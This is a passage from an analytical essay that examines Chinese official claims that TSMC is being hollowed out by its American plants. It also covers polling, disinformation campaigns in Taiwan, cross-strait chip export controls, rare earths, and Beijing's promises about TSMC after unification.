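Peng's strongest-sounding evidence counts against him, because the worse Arizona's finances are, the more reason TSMC has to keep as many fabs in Taiwan as customers and governments allow. He cited reports that labour at TSMC's American plants costs more than twice as much as in Taiwan and equipment depreciation up to four times as much, and that the gross profit margin is one-eighth of that in Taiwan. Other estimates are much milder, including one from the financial firm Macquarie, cited by Global Times, that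 put production costs 30% higher and expected only a small loss of profitability.

### Where the worry has a basis

The first step is largely true. Trump has accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry and threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips. He also set an initial "reciprocal" tariff of 32% on Taiwanese goods, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States*. But Arisa Liu, a chip analyst at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that military tension in the Taiwan Strait had also made TSMC consider spreading out its factories. If she is right, Beijing's military pressure contributed to the move its spokespeople condemn.

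The DPP has also consented, since the government approves each injection of capital, but the motive Beijing gives is much less certain. A tariff cut from 32% to 15% is reason enough for a trading economy to make concessions, whatever its leaders think about independence. Dotson also noted in 2023 that the DPP government had taken no steps to change the island's constitutional framework as the Republic of China.

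Taiwan does have a great deal to lose. Shih Jun-ji, a former vice premier, calculated in a December 2025 presentation that TSMC made up 43% of the value of Taiwan's stock market, up from 35% in July 2024. The company pays NT$233.4 billion a year in tax, compared with the NT$1.08 trillion Taiwan collects in total corporate income tax. Because the economy depends so heavily on TSMC, even slower growth at the company would hurt. That dependence also gives a government of any party in Taipei a strong reason to resist an actual loss.

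Opposition politicians have pressed the charge hardest. Ma Ying-jeou, president from 2008 to 2016 and a member of the Kuomintang (KMT), called the US$100 billion investment of March 2025 a major security crisis and asked whether Lai was selling TSMC as "protection money", according to Zhang and Shi. In December 2022, Hioe judged that the opposition was using the issue to damage trust in the United States. But he thought the concern that Washington might later want to do without TSMC was real, and said the United States had more leverage than Taiwan.

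The views of Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, support the charge less than Beijing's supporters suggest. He has doubted that America can compete in chipmaking and said that costs there are 50% higher. But the report that he had "sounded the alarm" about hollowing out took that phrase from a headline in the China Times, a pro-Beijing newspaper in Taiwan, according to *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (Robbins, 2023). In March 2023 he said of the American policy of slowing China's progress in chips, "I have no quarrel and I support it."

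The fifth step, abandonment, assumes that the United States supports Taiwan because of its chips. Templeman and Mastro, in *Deepening US-Taiwan Cooperation through Semiconductors*, answer that American interests in Taiwan are much older than its chip companies and will outlast them. They are right about the history, since Washington was protecting the island in the 1950s. But chips may still add to American support now, and a president who bargains over everything may value an ally by what it supplies. One analyst told the American broadcaster NPR (Valentine, 2025) that the future of the silicon shield depended on whether Trump was satisfied or pushed for more. Sixteen months later, TSMC added another US$100 billion.

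The sixth step would not follow even if the first five were sound. A fab in Nanjing is as much outside Taiwan's economy as a fab in Phoenix. TSMC already has a fab in Nanjing, limited to older chips because neither Taipei nor Washington allows it to invest in advanced capacity on the mainland. When Taiwanese politicians worried about industry hollowing out in the 1990s and 2000s, they usually meant factories moving to China.

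### What the polls measured

Zhang and Shi, citing a February 2025 poll by the think tank of the Foundation for the People, reported that more than 80% of Taiwan's residents opposed transferring TSMC's advanced technology to the United States. The chairman is Johnny Chiang, a KMT politician and the deputy speaker of Taiwan's legislature, so the foundation leans towards the opposition.

The number is real, but the poll question was narrower than China Daily implied. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the foundation asked how people would respond if Trump demanded that TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre manufacturing technology, and 84.8% said they would oppose it while 10.9% would support it. Lu (2025), in *Majority in Taiwan opposes TSMC tech transfer to U.S*, adds that 60.8% were strongly opposed. A respondent could resent a foreign president's demand for the company's best technology and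 still accept an Arizona plant that TSMC owns and runs.

The foundation also published its results a week before TSMC announced the US$100 billion investment. The Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation's *March 2025 Public Opinion Poll* (2025) found that 43.8% of adults viewed the announcement negatively and 42.8% positively. China Daily printed the older, more lopsided figure.

### Covert messages and the problem of origin

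Some of the alarm in Taiwan has come from people who hid their identities. Doublethink Lab, an independent Taiwanese research group, found about 2,900 items of "suspicious information" from Chinese actors or accounts, beginning in December 2021, just after the "Broken Nest" paper appeared. Many of the messages were about TSMC, according to Robbins. The Lab found the claim that "The United States is hollowing out TSMC" in April 2022, eight months before the Global Times editorial. Later messages claimed, before the local elections that November, that the DPP was selling TSMC and that a plane carrying the company to America had taken off.

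Robbins does not explain how the Lab identified the accounts as Chinese, or how many of the 2,900 items concerned TSMC. A count of messages also does not measure how many people believed them. The DPP did badly in those elections, but Robbins concedes that the reasons may have been unrelated.

One such message, which reached the Taiwan FactCheck Center in November 2022, claimed that the DPP had sold TSMC to the United States, that eight airliners were ready to take 300 or 400 key employees and their families to Arizona, and that Taiwan was paying for everything. The fact-checkers found from TSMC's accounts that the company was paying for the plant itself. Experts told them that TSMC had decided to build at Washington's request, which confirmed part of the story. The message mixes the traditional characters used in Taiwan with the simplified ones used on the mainland. It may be a badly converted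 mainland original, or someone in Taiwan may have written it using handwriting input on a phone.

*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, a larger study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, used messages that users of the chat app Line had sent to the fact-checking site Cofacts, where volunteers label them. The researchers sorted the false ones by topic with a language model. The largest topic, with 10,826 entries, was attacks on relations with the United States. Technology accounted for 25.2% of the narratives about America, less than the economy (33.1%) or Ukraine (28.8%). The technology category covers more than TSMC, and the sample contains only messages that somebody found suspicious enough to forward, so it cannot show how much of all online talk was false.

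The researchers also looked for coordination on PTT, a Taiwanese forum that shows each user's internet address. They linked any two accounts that had commented on at least 200 of the same posts, and found one distinct cluster. Its activity jumped at 10 a.m. Taipei time, a pattern that earlier studies had associated with Chinese content farms, and it included American addresses that were probably disguised. This is good evidence that some accounts were working together, but weaker evidence of who ran them, and the researchers warn against attributing messages by internet address alone.

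A shared phrase also does not show who coined it. The Information Operations Research Group, a Taiwanese civilian organisation, traced 84 narratives that cast doubt on the United States over about three years. Taiwanese actors had created 44 of them, and actors linked to the Chinese state had helped to spread 70, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. At least 30 narratives must therefore have begun in Taiwan before Chinese actors amplified them. The Wire China may have been right to call the hollowing-out story one of China's most aggressive misinformation campaigns in Taiwan, but that does not establish who first had the idea.

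Phrases also move from the mainland to Taiwan. Dotson describes a set of graphics mocking American diplomacy that a former KMT legislator, Tsai Cheng-yuan, posted on Facebook in February 2023. The graphics used simplified characters, an odd choice for a Taiwanese audience, and Chinese state media then praised them as Tsai's own wit. Dotson calls this "propaganda laundering", because state media present material that probably came from the mainland as a Taiwanese view. The TAO often quotes "public opinion on the island", which makes it hard to tell whether a phrase began in Taiwan or on the mainland. To find out, a researcher would need the earliest version of the message and evidence of who controlled the account that posted it.

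## Export controls, rare earths and Beijing's offer of chip cooperation

By 2026 the TAO had mostly stopped inviting Taiwanese companies to the mainland when it criticized the Arizona plants, but its spokespeople still invite them when discussing export controls. On 17 June 2026 Chen Binhua said that Taiwanese businesses were welcome on the mainland and would benefit from a "stable, open and innovation-driven environment", according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026).

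Beijing calls the policy behind this offer "integrated development". The mainland promises Taiwanese people and companies much the same treatment as its own, so that they will invest and move there and join its supply chains. In an August 2022 speech, Liu Jieyi (2022), then the TAO's director, linked the policy to the "spiritual integration" of people on both sides and to progress towards unification. In September 2023 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council made Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, a demonstration zone for the policy. Taiwanese residents there can get public housing, health cover and schooling on the same terms as locals, according to the Lowy Institute's *After annexation*, a study of Chinese writings on how to govern Taiwan.

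When Taipei or Washington restricts trade in chips, Beijing calls it decoupling. Chen Binhua uses the phrase *tuogou duanlian*, "decoupling and breaking chains", in *台当局拟严管AI芯片输入大陆 国台办回应* (孙, 2026). The phrase implies that trade with the mainland is the natural state of the market and that any limit on it is political. But integrated development is also a political programme. The Lowy Institute found that Chinese writers openly say it aims to build lasting dependence as well as efficient markets. Sheng Jiuyuan and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University concluded that cross-strait supply chains had weakened since the US–China trade war and called on the government to strengthen them.

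Accepting the offer also carries a risk for engineers. On 15 September 2026 China brought in rules that let it stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger the security of key industries or technologies. Beijing regards Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens. Focus Taiwan reported that a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles China policy, listed chip and high-tech staff among five groups at risk. The warning does not show that China has held anyone under the rules.

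### Tsinghua Unigroup's approach in 2015

Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed technology group controlled by Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a blunter version of the offer in 2015. That October it agreed to buy 25% of Powertech, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests memory chips, for NT$19.4 billion, the Taipei Times reported. Its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, also wanted to merge two of his companies with MediaTek, Taiwan's largest chip designer, but Taiwan barred mainland investment in chip design. At a forum in Beijing, Zhao said "trade is a two-way street" and urged the Chinese government to threaten a ban on sales of Taiwanese chips unless Taipei allowed such investment, according to Ken Liu (2015), in *Tsinghua Unigroup of China Makes Bold Headway into Taiwan's IC Industry*.

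Ten years later, DPP spokesperson Han Ying said at a press conference attacking the KMT's record that Zhao had also boasted of buying TSMC (DPP, 2025). News reports from 2015 support a narrower claim. Ken Liu described Zhao's interest in MediaTek and named TSMC only as a company that a sales ban would hurt.

Asked about Chinese investors on 7 November 2015, TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, said he would consider selling them a stake "if the price is right and it is beneficial to shareholders", according to Patterson (2015), in *TSMC Open to Selling Stake to Chinese Investors*. Chang had in mind NT$280 a share, twice the market price, and said that a 25% stake would cost at least US$30 billion, according to CDRinfo, which cites Nikkei. That minimum was almost two-thirds of the US$47 billion that Unigroup planned to invest in total over five years, so his answer was close to a polite refusal.

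On 16 November Zhao suspended his plans for further investment in Taiwan. "The regulations do not allow it, so what's the point of talking," he told Reuters, according to Fortune's *China's Tsinghua Is On A $47 Billion Spree* (2015). Taiwan's government then considered relaxing the rules, eeNews Europe reported, but the DPP won the presidency two months later. Zhao spoke for a company, and his threat of a sales ban was advice to Beijing, not policy. Still, the episode shows how access to the mainland market can serve as both an invitation and a threat.

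### The 2025 blacklist and Pax Silica

In June 2025 Taiwan put 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, on an export control list, so Taiwanese companies now need a licence to sell to them. The TAO's Zhu Fenglian said the DPP was helping Washington suppress mainland companies in return for support for independence. According to Global Times' *Mainland slams DPP for ‘selling out’ Taiwan amid US tariffs*, she vowed "forceful measures" to protect normal trade but did not say what they would be.

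On 9 July China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) to eight Taiwanese organisations working mainly in defence, aerospace and shipbuilding. The ministry accused them of helping to arm Taiwan for independence. The timing fits Zhu's threat, but the targets and stated reason do not, so the ban is at most an indirect reply to the chip list.

That December Taiwanese representatives attended the first summit of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to build AI supply chains, from minerals to chips, among friendly countries. On 24 December the TAO's Peng Qing'en objected that Washington was giving "Taiwan independence" supporters a stage, according to the translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. He also said that a "democratic supply chain" broke market principles and sold off Taiwan's best industries. Only the second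 complaint concerns chips, and since Beijing objects to Taiwanese officials at most international meetings, Peng would probably have criticised the summit whatever its subject. He threatened no countermeasure in his reply.

### From smuggled servers to rare earths

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but breaking the American rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan. In May 2026, Taiwanese authorities detained suspected AI chip smugglers in the first known case of its kind, and had to charge them with falsifying documents. The suspects had allegedly sent servers to Hong Kong through Japan. In June, officials were considering controls on sales to every customer in China, probably for chips above a set level of computing power, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's report *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026).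 The controls would let prosecutors treat the smuggling itself as a crime.

Chen Binhua replied on 17 June that, if the reports were true, the DPP was "recklessly" pushing decoupling. "Recklessly" is Xinhua's translation of *sangxin bingkuang*, which is closer to "deranged". Chen predicted that Taiwan would lose its industrial advantages faster, then welcomed its companies to the mainland. He announced no penalty, and Taipei continued working on the controls.

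In October, Beijing was instead defending its own export controls. China had put some rare-earth materials, magnets and processing technology under export licensing in 2025. Motors in automated factories commonly use rare-earth magnets, and TSMC had surveyed suppliers about motors without them, according to a Reuters report reprinted in *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (Smith, 2026). The account came from three industry executives whom TSMC had briefed. Only one attributed the survey to fear of Chinese disruption, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths* (2026). Two said the talks were at an early stage and had not led to large-scale adoption, Newtalk reported.

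On 28 October Chen Binhua called the reports "inconsistent with the facts" and said they had "ulterior motives", according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). He did not identify an error in them. He said China's measures were meant to "regulate exports", not to "prohibit exports", and that the real risk to the chip industry came from those who suppressed mainland technology companies. He ended by inviting Taiwanese industry to join in integrated development.

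Chen Binhua's distinction is partly fair, because a licensing system lets goods through. But Taiwan's 2025 list is also a licensing system, and the TAO had called that a blockade. For a buyer, the important questions are how often the government grants licences and how far politics affects its decisions. Even without proof of a planned cut-off, TSMC has reason to look for other motors if it depends on a licence from a government in dispute with its own.

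### The November 2026 controls

On 2 November a committee of Taiwan's legislature was due to hold a hearing on a trade-law amendment proposed by DPP legislators. The amendment would ban unlicensed exports to the mainland of specified chips, key materials, components and chipmaking equipment, including shipments routed through other places. Offenders would face up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that cited Taiwanese media. Trade officials replied that existing law let them publish control lists.

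Separately, the economics ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The plan was based on the US–Taiwan trade agreement of February 2026, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026).

Zhu Fenglian replied on 4 November that such controls obstructed normal business and that attempts to blockade the mainland "have never been and will never be able to halt progress", according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). She also called for more cooperation between companies on the two sides. Her reported reply included no Chinese countermeasure. The measure the TAO had objected to did not yet exist, and on 6 December Taiwan's economics ministry was still "reviewing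 supporting measures" and gave no details, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

### Objecting to controls that supposedly fail

Two claims in Zhu's answer seem to conflict, because if controls cannot stop China's progress, it is not obvious why Beijing should mind them.

The claim that export controls "cannot halt" China can be true, and the complaint about them sincere, if the controls harm both sides without being decisive. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip legally may pay a smuggler, wait, or use a worse chip, and still reach its goal later, while the Taiwanese supplier loses a customer. An analyst quoted in the June 2025 Global Times report said that over 30 Taiwanese companies had supplied Huawei in recent years, in deals worth tens of billions of Taiwan dollars.

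But in June 2025 the TAO's Zhu made a stronger claim, that decoupling would not even delay the mainland's industrial upgrading. If that were right, the mainland would lose nothing that mattered to its development, and Beijing could let the DPP damage Taiwan's exporters. Sympathy for those exporters might explain a complaint, but hardly "forceful measures".

The smuggling is evidence against the stronger claim. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to the US Congress that people were smuggling the company's powerful chips abroad, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Buyers would have little reason to smuggle chips if they could get equally good Chinese ones at home. Xinhua ended its report of Zhu's remarks by saying that China's computing power for AI had grown 146% in the year to September 2026. This fast growth supports the "cannot halt" claim, but it doesn't show whether the controls caused a delay,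 because growth might have been faster without them.

Beijing may also have a political reason. A Taiwanese law that was written to match American rules and treats the mainland as a foreign military risk would offend Beijing even if it made no practical difference to chip buyers.

### Taipei's security case

Taipei argues that advanced chips strengthen the military that threatens it. Washington had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. In June 2025 Lai's government reached the same conclusion and blacklisted Huawei and its production partner, SMIC, according to the Taipei Times. Taiwan would be the army's most likely target, so it has a more direct interest than the United States in keeping advanced chips out of the army's hands. The planned criminal law would close a gap, since prosecutors can currently punish a smuggler only if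 they prove that paperwork was forged.

The DPP also cites technology theft. Its spokesperson Wu Cheng said investigators had uncovered more than 51 cases of Chinese economic espionage from 2022 to 2024, some involving illegal recruitment of chip engineers and others involving shell companies (DPP). This count comes from a party arguing with its rival. These cases also support laws against spying more than limits on chip sales, because a ban on exporting servers does not prevent illegal recruitment.

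The TAO is right that American pressure shaped the policy. Officials considered the June plan as part of continuing trade talks with Washington, and the economics ministry cites the February trade agreement as a basis for wider controls. But the policy may also serve Taiwan's own interests. Taipei has hesitated to use chips as leverage in other disputes. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its office there, then reversed the decision two days later.

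### What Beijing promises after unification

Official promises about Taiwan's economy after unification are general. In the August 2022 white paper, the State Council promised to protect private property in Taiwan and described a future with larger markets and steadier supply chains. It made Taiwan's autonomy conditional on China's sovereignty, security and "development interests", which a government short of advanced chips could easily take to include TSMC. The paper does not name TSMC or set out a plan for the chip industry. In a speech a week later, Liu Jieyi praised the white paper and integrated development but did not mention property or chips.

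Beijing made a more specific promise in 2001. Qian Qichen, then a vice-premier, said that Taiwan's entrepreneurs would keep their property, that the mainland would not take "a single cent" of Taiwan's tax revenue, and that Taiwan would remain a separate customs territory, according to the Lowy Institute. A separate customs territory could in principle set its own export rules. Beijing has since moved towards "complete" unification, and Chinese scholars now describe autonomy as something the central government grants and can take back.

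TAO spokespeople often name TSMC when complaining about current events. In a Lowy Institute study, Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette found that neither the party-state nor Chinese scholars had published a detailed plan for managing the company. They reviewed academic and policy writing from 2019 to 2025 but had no access to classified documents, so an unpublished plan may exist. They also found no evidence that a wish to control TSMC drives Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

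They also argue that Beijing could use TSMC without nationalising it. It could leave the shareholders in place and decide which countries received the chips, or control the company through its supply of critical minerals. Beijing would then formally keep its promise on private property, but the shares would lose much of their value if TSMC needed its permission to sell chips to Nvidia.

One scholar, Jin Canrong of Renmin University, did discuss ownership. Jin, who is known for provocative remarks, said that "one country, two systems" would lapse if China took Taiwan by war. Some industries "might be taken back, possibly including TSMC", and a provincial party committee would run them. Both he and Chen Wenling assumed that the company was China's to recover, but neither held an office with the power to turn that view into policy.

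Chinese writers are less confident about the people who run the industry. According to the Lowy Institute, some acknowledge, often indirectly, that Taiwan's engineers could leave or stop cooperating, and that capital could leave too. They also cite Hong Kong, where close economic ties and rising living standards did not prevent mass opposition to Beijing. Their account of integrated development therefore gives little reason to expect access to the mainland market to keep TSMC's engineers at work after unification.
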